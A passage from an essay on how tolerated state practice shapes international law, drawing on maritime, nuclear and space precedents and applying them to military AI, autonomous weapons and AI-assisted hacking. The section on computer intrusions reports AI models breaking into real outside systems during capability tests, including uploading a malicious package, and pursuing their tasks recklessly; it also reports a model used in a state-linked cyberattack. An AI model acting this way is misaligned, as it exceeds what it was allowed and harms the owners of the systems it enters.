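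The United States and Britain protested, so nobody could later say that they had consented, but their protests did not prevent seizures. In November 1954 the Peruvian navy seized five ships of the Greek shipowner Aristotle Onassis's whaling fleet and released them only after a fine of about $3 million. Ecuador and Peru went on to seize dozens of American tuna boats. Congress refunded the owners' fines, so American taxpayers paid for maintaining the legal objection.

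States also tried to settle the matter by treaty. In 1960 a proposal for a six-mile territorial sea and a further six-mile fishing zone failed by a single vote at a United Nations conference. Some governments then acted alone, but softened the effect on foreign fleets. When Canada introduced a 12-mile fishing zone in 1964, it let countries with treaty rights or "traditional rights" keep fishing there while they negotiated. Gotlieb and Dalfen list Britain, Denmark, Norway, Portugal and Spain among them, with separate terms for France and the United States.

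Iceland was less patient. It extended its fishing limit to 50 miles in 1972, and its coastguard began cutting the nets of British trawlers. Britain sent warships and went to the ICJ, which ruled in July 1974 that Iceland could not enforce the new limit against British boats. Iceland ignored the judgment and claimed 200 miles the following year. It also hinted that it might close the NATO air base at Keflavík, which mattered much more to Washington than fishing rights did. Britain gave in on 1 June 1976.

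Seven months later Britain had its own 200-mile fishing limit. The United States and the Soviet Union introduced theirs in March 1977. Governments wrote the 200-mile exclusive economic zone into the Law of the Sea Convention of 1982. In 1985, 38 years after Chile's claim, the ICJ found it "incontestable" that the zone had become customary law.

The long-distance fishing fleets of countries such as Britain, Japan, Spain and the Soviet Union lost out. But these countries also had coasts, so they gained zones of their own, and once their neighbours had closed their waters, they had little reason to leave their own open. The United States held out longest over tuna, arguing until 1990 that the fish migrated too widely for any coastal state to own. Its objection was persistent enough to meet the legal standard, but American boats still had to fish in waters patrolled by other countries' navies.

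The new zone gave coastal states rights over the fish within 200 miles but left other freedoms of the high seas in place there. Foreign ships may still sail through the zone, aircraft may fly over it, and companies may lay cables in it. Maritime powers would hardly have accepted the zone without these freedoms.

A country that wants to keep satellites out cannot take this route. It can send a patrol boat to arrest a trawler, but very few countries could interfere with a satellite, and those that could have satellites of their own to lose. The equatorial states made a claim much like Chile's but had no way to enforce it.

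### Nuclear tests in the atmosphere

The United States exploded the first nuclear device in July 1945, and for the next 18 years the nuclear powers tested in the open air. Many of the tests were in the Pacific, where the United States and Britain warned shipping away from large areas of the high seas. In 1955 Myres McDougal and a co-author defended the American hydrogen bomb tests as, in the words of their title, "Lawful Measures for Security". They argued, roughly, that the freedom of the seas includes any reasonable use of them, and that navies had always closed off areas for gunnery practice.

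Some governments had spoken out about these tests. On 1 March 1954 fallout from an American test covered the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat outside the declared danger area. All 23 of its crew fell ill and one died. The next month India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million in compensation, but stated that it did so without reference to any legal liability, and so did not concede that the test was unlawful.

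In November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons, though no treaty required it. The Soviet Union ended the pause after nearly three years, on 1 September 1961, and two months later it exploded the largest bomb ever tested. The United States then resumed atmospheric tests. In July 1962 it set off a 1.4-megaton weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the radiation damaged several satellites, including Ariel 1, Britain's first.

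In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They had wanted a complete ban, but could not agree on inspections. The Americans asked for seven a year inside the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev offered no more than three. Underground explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes, so the negotiators left them out. Tests in the open air scatter radioactive dust that other countries can collect, so each side could check the other from outside its territory.

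The exception also meant that the superpowers gave up little by signing the treaty. Both moved their tests underground and went on developing weapons. *Technological Challenge to the Shared Environment* (1972) notes that Japan and Canada protested against an American underground test on Amchitka Island, Alaska, in November 1971. The United States had carried out the test anyway, and the treaty gave the two countries no ground for stopping it unless radioactive debris crossed a border.

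France and China had the most to lose from the treaty because they were years behind and had barely begun to test, and neither signed it. France continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, even though more than a hundred states had signed the treaty prohibiting such tests.

Australia and New Zealand took France to the ICJ in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests. Before the court could decide whether such tests were illegal under customary law, French leaders announced that the 1974 series would be the last and that France would test underground from then on. In December 1974 the court held that these public statements were legally binding because the French government had intended them to be, and it dismissed the cases because they no longer had a purpose. A government can therefore limit its own freedom by making a promise, even without a treaty or a promise in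 return. But the court looked for an intention to be legally bound, and governments often avoid expressing one.

### The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit

The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is the limit most closely tied to the freedom that followed Sputnik, because it prohibited one use of that freedom. The ban also came before anyone had put such a weapon in orbit, so it is the case most like an AI red line drawn in advance.

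The 1961 principles did not clearly prohibit an orbital bomb. People feared one, especially after Khrushchev boasted in 1961 that the rockets that had carried cosmonauts could carry other loads to any point on Earth. In September 1962 the Pentagon's deputy secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that the United States had no programme to put such weapons into orbit. Mexico proposed a treaty in June 1963, and that September the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the General Assembly that his government was ready for an agreement. On 17 October the Assembly adopted resolution 1884 by acclamation. The resolution welcomed the American and Soviet governments' stated intentions and called on all states not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies.

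Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty made this recommendation binding in 1967, with hardly any change in substance. The rule went from a pair of national statements to a vote to a treaty in less than five years.

Article IV's ban is narrow. It does not cover the superpowers' main weapons, because a missile that arcs through space on its way to a target is not "in orbit". The Soviet Union soon tested the ban's limits with a missile, in development since the mid-1960s, that would enter a low orbit and fire a braking rocket before going once round the Earth. In November 1967 the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, announced the discovery but said it did not break the treaty, since the weapon would not complete an orbit and the tests had carried no warhead. He could have taken the opposite view, and by conceding the point he narrowed the new prohibition within a month of its coming into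 force.

Article IV also permits conventional weapons in orbit. In September 2026 the United States acknowledged for the first time that it had some there, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). Air Force Secretary Troy Meink did not say what they do.

The 1963 ban is especially useful as evidence because the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing about spy satellites at the same time. In October they agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. In December they adopted a declaration without the Soviet clause against spy satellites. Both uses of orbit depended on freedom of passage, and the Soviet Union had denounced espionage at least as loudly as anyone had denounced orbital bombs. The chief difference was what each side would have had to give up. The United States already relied on its reconnaissance satellites and had no good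 substitute for them over Soviet territory. Neither side relied on bombs in orbit, and both had a better alternative in ground-based missiles, which are cheaper to maintain, easier to control and ready to fire at any moment, whereas a satellite has to wait until its orbit brings it near the target.

This also explains why the superpowers accepted a ban without inspections. A few hidden bombs in orbit would have added little to arsenals of thousands of warheads, so neither had much to gain by cheating.

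In early 2024 American officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use in space. That April Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution, proposed by the United States and Japan, that would have reaffirmed the treaty, and China abstained. The veto did not change Russia's obligations. President Vladimir Putin had said in February that Russia opposed nuclear weapons in space, and by the ICJ's reasoning in the *Nicaragua* case, such a denial supports the rule. In October 2025 the United States (2025) again called on all countries to respect the prohibition. If Russia did put a nuclear weapon in orbit, it would break an explicit promise, and earlier tolerance would not excuse the breach.

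### Anti-satellite tests

A country can test an anti-satellite weapon by firing a missile from the ground at one of its own satellites. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022), there had been 16 destructive anti-satellite tests of all kinds since the first Soviet one in 1968, and they had produced more than 6,300 pieces of debris. The Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* reports that China's test of January 2007 created over 3,500 pieces large enough to track, and that more than 2,500 of them were still in orbit 18 years later. After Russia destroyed a satellite in November 2021, the seven people on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, sheltered in their capsules.

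Other governments condemned these tests, but usually called them reckless rather than illegal. The Outer Space Treaty requires states to consult before activities that might harmfully interfere with those of other states, but governments have rarely used that clause. This tolerance harmed every state with satellites in the path of the debris, including the states that created the debris.

On 18 April 2022 the United States became the first country to promise not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles fired from the Earth. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) called this a voluntary moratorium and noted that no international legal framework prohibited such tests. In December 2022 the General Assembly endorsed the idea in resolution 77/41, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. According to a US statement to the UN space committee, 38 states had made the commitment by 2024.

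That support is broad, but it comes mostly from countries that have never had such a weapon. Only China, India, Russia and the United States have shown that they can destroy a satellite this way. According to the Secure World Foundation's *Direct Ascent Antisatellite Missile Tests*, China, India and Russia support neither the moratorium nor the resolution. A new custom needs the practice of the states it specially affects, and three of these four do not support this one. If a prohibition did form, China and Russia, which voted against the resolution, would have a strong claim to be persistent objectors.

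The pledge still stood in October 2026, but the United States gave it little support. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* points out that Congress has never made it law, so any administration can drop it. Two congressional resolutions backing the UN vote, introduced in December 2022, lapsed soon afterwards. In July 2026 American diplomats gave a UN working group seven proposals for responsible behaviour in orbit, but did not include the pledge. The ICJ's reasoning about France would probably not make the pledge binding, because it is hard to find an intention to be legally bound. The United States presented its commitment as a norm that it hoped others would adopt, and its officials now say that they prefer voluntary rules.

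Congress acted on this subject once before, in 1985, when it barred American tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union refrained from its own. The following year, President Ronald Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban.

One obstacle is that an anti-satellite missile is nearly identical to a missile interceptor. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a projectile fired at speed *v* travels at most v²/g along the ground, where *g* is the strength of gravity, but rises v²/2g, or half as far, if fired straight up. An interceptor that can carry its payload 2,000 kilometres could therefore lift it about 1,000 kilometres, higher than many satellites fly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026), which gives this example, argues that states should ban only the tests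 that make debris, since these add little to what a country can learn from its missile defence programme. Such a ban would leave the weapons themselves in place, as the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did with nuclear weapons.

The argument is sensible, and the ban would be easy to police because anyone with good radar can see the debris. It has not persuaded the governments that matter, partly because they are bargaining over the larger question of weapons in orbit. China and Russia want a treaty against placing them there. The United States opposes one and plans to station missile interceptors in orbit. In 2025 only it and Israel voted against the General Assembly's annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space, according to Raju's *Space security governance* (2026). The Lowy Institute's article suggests that each side offers binding rules only where it would give up little. Meanwhile,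 the pledge's subject, missiles launched from the ground, is becoming less central. On 1 December 2026 the Pentagon confirmed that China had recently tested a space-based weapon, as Scripps News' *Pentagon says China recently tested a space weapon* (2026) reported. The pledge does not cover weapons already in orbit, whether Chinese or American.

The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 is a reason not to dismiss the pledge. It was also voluntary, and although it collapsed completely, a treaty followed within two years of its collapse. But the two countries that had done nearly all the testing supported that treaty.

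### Tolerating something without conceding it

A government that fears a precedent can let an activity go ahead while stating on record that it has no legal consequences. The best example comes from the International Geophysical Year (IGY), for which the superpowers announced their satellites.

Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. For the IGY, twelve countries planned some fifty stations there, many of them on land that another participant claimed. The Soviet Union, for example, built its main base, Mirny, in the Australian sector. A state can acquire territory by openly exercising authority there for long enough without protest, so Australia might have weakened its claim by not objecting to a permanent Soviet base. But a protest would have disrupted the research.

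When the organisers met in Paris in July 1955, Argentina and Chile put on record that the arrangements for the International Geophysical Year were temporary and would not change the participants' existing legal relations in Antarctica. The others went along with this, but it was only a gentlemen's agreement, and it became inadequate when the Soviet Union made clear that its scientists would stay after 1958. In May 1958 the United States invited the other eleven countries to negotiate a treaty, which all twelve signed on 1 December 1959.

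Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, nothing that anyone does while the treaty is in force can be "a basis for asserting, supporting or denying a claim" to territory. Nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. The treaty did not require claimants to give up their existing claims or other countries to recognise them. In 1978 Argentina flew a pregnant woman to one of its bases, where she gave birth to the first person known to have been born on the continent. Under Article IV, the birth could not strengthen Argentina's territorial claim.

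Governments could have adopted a similar clause for satellites. It might have provided that no flight during the IGY would support or weaken any state's claim to the space above its territory. In the same month that Washington proposed to freeze the law in Antarctica, the State Department's legal adviser told a Senate committee that the IGY had not taken away the United States' right to object to satellites. But he said this after the first launches, and no other government had agreed to it.

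In Antarctica, seven governments had claims to protect, and the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to keep the option of making their own, so everyone had a use for the clause. For orbit, by contrast, both launching powers wanted their flights to set a precedent, and Eisenhower's officials had taken care to avoid any wording that implied a need for consent. The countries underneath had reason to ask for a reservation, but few of them seem to have realized that they had a legal position to protect.

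A clause limited to the IGY would also have expired at the end of 1958, whereas Antarctica's reservation works because it has no end date. The satellites of the next three years would still have counted as precedent, and the freedom would probably have become law at about the same time.

States can also try to make a reservation by majority vote. In the late 1960s, mining companies were becoming interested in lumps of manganese, nickel and copper on the deep ocean floor, and developing countries feared that industrial states would take them under the freedom of the high seas. On 15 December 1969, in resolution 2574 D, the General Assembly declared that states and companies were bound not to exploit the deep seabed until an international regime governed it, and that nobody would recognise any claim to the area in the meantime. The vote was 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions, and both superpowers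 voted against.

The resolution was weak as a ban. The states with the technology to mine the seabed had opposed it, and in 1980 the United States passed a law to license such mining, which it considered a freedom of the high seas. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under that law. The United States never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, which put the seabed under an international authority, and has maintained its objection for more than half a century.

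But even without a ban, if a company had begun mining in 1975, its government could not have claimed that the rest of the world had silently accepted it, because 62 states had already objected by voting for the resolution. Such a vote is easier to obtain than a treaty. It cannot make the activity illegal for states that object to the resolution, but it can stop them from treating other states' silence as permission.

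The tactic may be useful again in space. In 2020 NASA awarded contracts to buy small amounts of lunar soil from private companies, including a Japanese firm and its subsidiary in Luxembourg. Sandler suggests that, by choosing foreign sellers, NASA signalled that international trade in lunar resources might already be lawful. Like Eisenhower's small satellite, the purchases are too modest to be worth disputing but could serve as a precedent for something larger. A government that opposes lunar mining would be wise to object now, even though nobody has mined anything yet.

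### When has reversal worked?

| Use | How long states had tolerated it | Who lost by the change | What ended the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign fishing within 200 miles of a coast | About 300 years | Long-distance fishing fleets | Seizures by coastal states, then imitation by the objectors |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | 18 years, with protests from 1954 | Mainly France and China, which refused to join | A treaty among the leading testers, who moved underground |
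| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Never deployed | Nobody very much | National statements, a UN resolution and a treaty |
| Destructive anti-satellite missile tests | Since the Cold War | States that want to keep testing | Not ended, except by those that made the pledge |

The age of a freedom has had little to do with whether states could limit it. States limited the freedom to fish, although it was by far the oldest of these freedoms. The seabed resolution came before any commercial mining had begun, yet it failed to bind the states it was aimed at. Acting early does help, because fewer people have invested in the activity, but it is a poor substitute for the agreement of those able to carry out the activity.

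States that had to give up a freedom usually kept another way of getting what they wanted. The nuclear powers could test underground, and they could aim missiles from the ground instead of from orbit. Even France accepted the end of atmospheric tests once it was ready to test underground. Fishing is the exception, since a trawler owner in Hull had no other fishing grounds like Iceland's to go to. The coastal states succeeded there because they could penalize the foreign fleets themselves, one boat at a time, until the fleets' governments preferred to have zones of their own.

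Visible harm led governments to negotiate, but it has not been enough to produce a rule. Debris from anti-satellite tests is as easy to detect as nuclear fallout was, and it threatens the states that cause it, yet no treaty bans these tests. Reliable inspection has not been essential where a state would gain little by cheating, as the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit shows.

All the limits that succeeded were also narrow. The 200-mile zone left ships free to pass, the test ban left the weapons in place, and Article IV left every other kind of satellite in orbit. A general rule that satellites need the consent of the countries below would be broader and harder to establish. The launching states have no substitute for flying over other countries, most of the countries below could not enforce the rule, and nearly all of them now depend on satellites for weather forecasts, navigation and communications.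 A ban on a particular payload or manoeuvre is much more likely to succeed, especially if its supporters propose it before any major power relies on it.

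## Which early uses of AI have governments tolerated?

Some armed forces already rely on AI, so it is too late to ban every military use before a major power depends on it. Other governments have not necessarily accepted those uses as lawful. The Soviet government launched Sputnik, but companies build most of today's advanced AI. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions, which *The International Law Commission perspective on non-State actors and customary international law* (2020) assesses, the conduct of non-state actors such as companies "is not practice that contributes to the formation" of customary law, though it may be relevant when lawyers assess what states do.

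Space law largely avoids this problem. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, governments must authorise and supervise their companies' activities in space and bear international responsibility for them. No general treaty imposes the same duties for AI. A company's new model therefore affects customary international law only through governments' actions or silence, such as when an army uses it, a regulator licenses it, or a foreign government learns that it has caused harm across a border and says nothing. The army's use is the best evidence because it is the state's own conduct.

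### Weapons that can fire by themselves

Automated weapons are older than the current debate about AI. In the 1960s, armed forces began to worry that human operators could not react fast enough to low-flying anti-ship missiles. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, by the political scientist Ingvild Bode (2025), describes the ship-mounted systems that followed. The American Phalanx, in service since the late 1970s, can track and target fully automatically. The French Crotale automates detection and tracking and gives its operator only a short time to intervene.

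Manufacturers advertise these features, so other governments have long known about them. Drone Wars' *Meaning-less human control* (2021) cites an estimate that 89 states, including Brazil, India and Japan, operate air defence systems, though not all of these systems have a fully automatic mode.

No government is known to have protested against automatic air defence as such. Iran came closest after the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Bode counts this among the disasters caused partly by the difficulty of supervising a complex system. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989, relying partly on the Chicago Convention, and the two governments settled in 1996. But Iran objected to the destruction of an airliner, and a human officer had ordered the ship to fire.

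Governments' silence about automatic air defence is weak evidence that they accept it as legal. A gun that shoots down a missile heading for its own ship rarely affects another state's rights, so other governments have little reason to react. Their silence about Sputnik, an 84-kilogram radio transmitter, is weak evidence for much the same reason.

Loitering munitions are harder to dismiss as harmless. They are small aircraft that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it. Armed forces have had them since the 1980s, and Bode reports that at least 15 have them now. The early Israeli Harpy could home in on radar stations without further human intervention, and many newer models attack people.

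In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used one such weapon, the Turkish Kargu-2, against militias in March 2020. The panel described it as a lethal autonomous weapon and said that it had attacked without human supervision. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out every mission. But Bode points out that STM had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". The advertisement does not show which mode the soldiers used.

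No state is known to have protested against the Kargu-2's autonomy. The militias were not a government, and their opponents were fighting on Libyan territory, so there was no obvious foreign victim. The panel was monitoring an arms embargo, under which it mattered who had supplied the weapon, not how it selected its targets. Most importantly, a government that wanted to object could not be sure that the autonomous attack had happened, whereas after Sputnik every foreign ministry knew what had passed overhead.

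### Does practice lower the standard of human control?

Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018) that autonomous weapons can change what governments regard as acceptable even if nobody makes a legal claim. Research on norms had concentrated on those that emerge from public debate, but Bode and Huelss argue that norms also emerge from the way armed forces develop, test and use weapons. An arrangement that works well can gradually become the norm, whether or not anyone has considered if it is right.

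Air defence is their main example. Armed forces automate a task because people are too slow to do it. The operator then supervises the system, and may have nothing useful to do until a decision is needed within seconds. The system is also too complex for the operator to understand fully. But because a person can still authorise or stop an attack, the armed forces regard the weapon as under human control. As more states adopt this arrangement, it comes to seem sufficient. If diplomats later agree that humans must control weapons, their governments may think they already meet that requirement.

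Bode (2023), in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, describes a norm, or shared understanding of what is appropriate, that formed in a "largely silent process". She does not call it customary law, noting that the practices are not uniform and widespread and that states have not consistently expressed a legal belief about them. The norm might eventually change how states interpret international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, or it might merely continue alongside that law.

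The law leaves plenty of room for this process, because no provision of humanitarian law explicitly requires a human to control each weapon. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, thought human control was simply assumed in the law, because people had always decided whether to use force.

The argument is convincing about what operators can and cannot do. Bode and her colleague Tom Watts examined 28 air defence systems, and the disasters they studied include two cases of friendly fire in Iraq in 2003 and the loss of three airliners. The evidence that governments have accepted a low standard for all weapons is weaker, because a navy that lets a gun fire automatically at missiles over the open sea has not thereby agreed to let a drone choose targets among the people in a town.

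Loitering munitions are a partial answer to this objection, because some are used against people under a similar arrangement. The anti-personnel models that Bode and Watts studied can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres, so the person who launches one may not know exactly what it will hit. A human may have to approve the strike, but many models appear able to attack without approval, and an army under pressure may eventually use that ability.

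Secrecy makes it hard to find out how often this happens. According to the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode's team cannot observe military exercises directly, especially in Russia and China. It compares public documents with informal conversations and with similar civilian technology. This method is sensible, but it provides better evidence of a weapon's capabilities than of what soldiers allow it to do.

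### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, a group of governmental experts adopted a set of elements for a future agreement.

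The elements include a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described it as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the final version depends on what a system can do, not on its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. He also said that the description covers a system that looks for any target of a given class, but not one that attacks a particular formation chosen by soldiers.

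On that reading, some weapons already in service are probably autonomous weapons, even if their crews usually operate them by hand. This is a significant change, since Bode found that when governments mentioned existing automatic systems in the talks at all, they ignored them as precedents, treated autonomous weapons as a future problem, or praised existing systems as models of human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes humanitarian law, had urged governments not to weaken the description.

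Türkiye, where STM makes the Kargu-2, recorded a reservation just before the group adopted its report. It was protecting its own freedom to build and use weapons rather than its right to object to other countries' weapons. It said that its acceptance of the text "should not be understood as an acknowledgement" that the wording reflected settled customary law. It added that the references to control and human judgment did not go beyond existing law, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

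Panama made the opposite reservation a week later. Its delegate stressed that the elements were not binding and said that nobody could interpret them in a way that conflicted with existing law, especially the prohibitions on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. His remarks appear in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

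At the same meeting, other governments agreed on the importance of human control while disagreeing about what should follow from it:

- Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide what form human control should take.
- The United States welcomed the group's explanation of control and human judgment, and proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about their practice to help shape the future agreement.
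- India warned against stigmatising new technology and preferred further discussion.
- Austria wanted a binding protocol that would separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones.
- South Africa also wanted negotiations, but thought they should stay within the convention.

Russia's position comes close to the outcome Bode fears, in which states all commit to human control but share no standard for it. The American proposal is reasonable, since rules written without knowledge of how armies work are unlikely to last. But it would give the most influence to states that already have such weapons and are willing to describe their use.

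The parties met again in November to decide what to do with the elements. Løvold (2026), who wanted a treaty, gives a detailed account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning on Saturday, 21 November, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the verb and the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer included them.

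The experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that states have put off deciding whether it will bind them. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers such weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

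The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told reporters that the drafting should clarify which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows subject to regulation (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Governments have therefore agreed that it is still an open question which of these weapons are lawful.

That makes it very difficult for any state to claim later that the world silently accepted autonomous weapons. The statements in Geneva have much the same effect as the General Assembly's vote against deep-sea mining in 1969. They are weaker as protests because most call for new rules without naming a weapon already in use and calling it illegal. Demanding a new prohibition can even suggest that the conduct is lawful until states agree on one. The Soviet Union had this problem when it proposed a ban on spy satellites, and Panama's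 reservation helps avoid it.

### Software that recommends targets

The Geneva talks are about weapons that can attack by themselves, so they largely leave out software that suggests a target to a human officer. Armed forces use such decision support systems to find patterns in large datasets or propose courses of action. According to Bode, the most widely reported cases are the American Project Maven and the use of these systems in the Russia-Ukraine war and the Israel-Hamas war that began in 2023.

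In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on an Israeli system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its information systems were tools for analysts, who had to check each target themselves. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he was deeply troubled by the reports, but he does not speak for any state.

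Many governments condemned Israel's conduct of the war, and South Africa accused it of genocide before the International Court of Justice in December 2023. The main complaints concerned civilian deaths, hunger and destruction, and would have been the same if officers had chosen every target by hand. Such complaints fit humanitarian law, which prohibits attacks on civilians however the attacker chooses targets. They are weak evidence of whether the governments that made them accept the targeting software.

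Israel said that people made the decisions, which presented its conduct as complying with the existing rules. It did not claim a right to let software decide, so other governments had no new claim to accept. Bode is concerned about the quality of the human check. People tend to trust a machine's answer too readily and to prefer action to inaction, and faster decisions leave them less time to think. A government could truthfully say that a human approved every strike, even if each approval took 20 seconds.

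More recent conflicts have made the practice harder to overlook. By 2025 Russia and Ukraine were using AI to analyse surveillance data and to keep drones on course when jamming cut the link to the pilot. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of American forces in the Middle East, said publicly that his forces were using AI to sift data in the war with Iran, and that humans would always decide what to shoot. Iran condemned the American attacks as illegal, but its objection did not depend on how the Americans had selected their targets.

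A public statement like Cooper's gives other governments something specific to respond to, but it leaves out most of what they would need for a legal protest. They do not know which strikes began with a software recommendation, how often the software was wrong or how carefully officers checked it. Their silence about those details may be due more to a lack of information than to approval.

Better evidence exists that governments accept the general idea of military AI. In 2023 dozens of them endorsed an American political declaration on its responsible use, under which senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of important systems. A call to action from an international summit in The Hague that year also recommends human oversight. Both texts are voluntary. By endorsing conditions for responsible use, governments accepted that armies would use AI, but not that any particular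 way of using it was lawful.

### Intrusions into computer systems

States already disagreed about the law on hacking before AI made much difference to hacking. In 2018 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said he was not persuaded that international law contained a specific rule against violating another state's sovereignty through cyber operations, beyond the ban on coercive intervention. The African Union took the opposite view in 2024, saying that a state breaks the law whenever it enters computer systems on another state's territory without authorisation.

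Governments often respond to foreign hacking with public accusations, sanctions or criminal charges, and less often with a claim that it broke international law. *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (Efrony and Shany, 2018) studied eleven cyber operations and found victims reluctant to describe them in legal terms. One reason is that many governments also spy through computer networks and do not want to condemn their own methods. General LeMay had a similar reason for not protesting about Sputnik.

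In November 2025 the American company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its AI model, Claude, to attack about thirty organisations around the world. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman objected to accusations made without evidence and said that China opposed hacking.

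If Anthropic was right about who was responsible, the operation was state conduct. But the accusation came from a company, which cannot make a protest in the legal sense, and China claimed no right to do what it was accused of. A secret operation that the suspected state denies is a very poor basis for customary law, because other states have no claim of legal right to accept and may not even know whether they were victims.

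The incidents of 2026 were different, because nobody had ordered an attack on a real target. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

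Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. That finding does not cover a separate incident reported by British government testers. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had also hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Meta and Google confirmed the intrusions.

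No diplomatic protest over these incidents has come to light, but there are good reasons for this besides tolerance. To protest, a foreign government would have to know that the models had entered a system on its territory and have a basis for holding another state responsible. A state is not normally responsible for a private company's conduct unless it directs or controls that conduct, or later adopts it as its own. If an American company's model enters another American company's network, that is usually a matter for American law.

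The companies also treated the intrusions as failures, so nobody was claiming a freedom to test models on other people's computers. When a company regrets an accident, governments' silence about it does not make later accidents of the same kind lawful.

A government's position would be weaker if it knew about repeated intrusions from its territory and did nothing. In 2015 a group of UN experts recommended that states not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving computer systems, and the General Assembly called on states to follow the group's recommendations. The norm is voluntary, and it is disputed whether it also reflects a binding duty. Now that the companies have disclosed the incidents, their governments can no longer say they do not know about them. If a government agency runs such a test itself, its conduct is state practice from the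 start.

### Known uses and known objections

| Use | Publicly known? | Known objections by states | Reservation of rights? | What the silence may reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic air defence | Yes, for decades | None to automation as such. Iran sued over Flight 655 | Türkiye and Panama, on autonomous weapons in general | Little effect on other states' rights |
| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | Partly. The manufacturer denied autonomous use | None known to its autonomy | None known on the incident | **Missing facts** about the mode used |
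| Targeting software in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran | Its existence, but few details | Legal objections to the wars and attacks, rarely to the software | None known on particular systems | **Secrecy**, and a focus on the results of attacks |
| State-linked hacking with AI | Mostly through companies' reports | Accusations, often without a specific legal claim | General statements on cyber law, not on AI | **Secrecy**, disputed responsibility and states' own spying |
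| Models entering real systems during tests, 2026 | Yes, after the companies disclosed it | No known diplomatic protest | None known | **Missing facts** about who was affected, and no state clearly responsible |

Automatic air defence is the closest parallel to the satellites that followed Sputnik, because many states have used it openly for decades without a known protest. Read narrowly, this practice supports only a permission to fire automatically at incoming missiles and aircraft while a person supervises. A government that cited it to justify using a drone that hunts people would have to explain why the difference in target does not matter.

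## Would tolerance of early AI uses bind later rule-makers?

Governments do sometimes stretch a precedent. American officials cited the tolerance of weather satellites in defence of spy satellites, and an army could cite its ship-mounted guns in defence of a drone that hunts people. The general worry about AI runs like this:

1. A government uses AI in some way openly and repeatedly.
2. The states that the use affects could object but do not.
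3. Governments come to treat the use as lawful.
4. Those who benefit from it can then block a ban.

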